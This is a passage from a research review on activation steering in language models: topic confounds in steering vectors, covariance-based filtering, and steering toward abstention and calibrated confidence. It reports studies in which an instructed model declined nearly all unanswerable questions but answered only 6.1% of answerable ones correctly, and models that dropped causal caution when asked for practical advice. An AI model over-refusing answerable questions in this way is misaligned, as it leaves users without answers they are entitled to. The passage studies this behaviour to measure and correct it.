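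In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that comes closer to an answer. They unbalanced the topics in the data for ten concepts so that about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A difference-of-means steering vector then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, which is 46% lower than the 0.565 with balanced topics. When they removed the topic component, the score rose to 0.583.

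Removing a component with a cosine of 0.849 left the means only about 53% as far apart in the remaining directions, yet steering worked almost twice as well. If the variance within the classes hardly changed, CDNV became about 3.6 times as high, which should have made steering worse on the separation view. The experiment did not measure CDNV, but it shows that much of the distance between two means can come from a difference that harms steering.

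This does not explain why separation and steerability usually rise together. Differences in vector length may be part of the reason. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that vectors were stronger when they came from questions where the model's representations of the competing answers were farther apart. Giving all the vectors the same length removed much of the difference in strength.

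### Steering a diffuse concept in practice

Asking for clarification, admitting ignorance and stating lower confidence may each need their own steering vector, so a researcher who wants a more cautious model should first decide which of these it lacks. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features associated with abstaining to steer a model that answers questions about images. Steering helped most when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question. It was much less effective when the correct answer was missing from the options. In that setting, the steered model handled both versions of a question correctly in 30% of cases, compared with 41% for a method that rejected answers with low probability.

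Each kind then needs matched examples. A pair should share its wording, topic, length and format, and differ only in the phrase that should change the behaviour. Comparing several responses to the same question, as Miao and Ungar did, serves the same purpose. Where matching is impossible, a researcher can try to filter the vector afterwards. Xenos and colleagues computed, for each concept, the matrix

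A = S_target − r · (average S of the other classes)

where each S measures how far a class's activations spread from the common centre in every direction, and r sets how strongly to penalise the spread of the other classes. They kept only the part of the steering vector that lies in the main directions of A. With the unbalanced topics, this reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, although the method used no topic labels.

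Tests of abstention must include questions that the model should answer, because it is easy to make a model abstain more. In one test by Hasanov and colleagues, the unsteered model answered 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 33.2% of the unanswerable ones. When instructed to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly. With steering, it declined 50.3% and answered 31.5% correctly, which is a better balance but still fewer correct answers than without steering.

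The best strength may also lie in the middle of the range. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) steered ten components of Qwen2.5-3B to reduce its stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11 at a strength of 0.5, then grew to 0.17 at 0.8. They also tried replacing the components' outputs with a fixed average, which removes the variation between inputs much as collapse would. In Llama 3.2 3B, this almost closed the gap but gave a worse Brier score than moderate steering (0.161 compared with 0.146, where lower is better). The Brier score also penalises confidence that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

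Finally, the behaviour needs checking on new kinds of input. The features that Hasanov and colleagues selected separated their training examples almost perfectly, but worked better on some benchmarks than on others. Another useful check is whether the vector changes the behaviour it targets more than it changes other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) accepted a set of test prompts only if the intended effect was at least 1.5 times the largest side effect.

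A change of context can remove a model's caution even without steering. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, correlations too weak to establish a cause. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgment in 92% to 100% of cases. When asked for practical advice based on the same data, they did so in 7% to 18%. A short request to reconsider the causal relationship restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases. A caution vector that works on exam questions could therefore fail when a manager asks what to do next, so the tests should include such requests.
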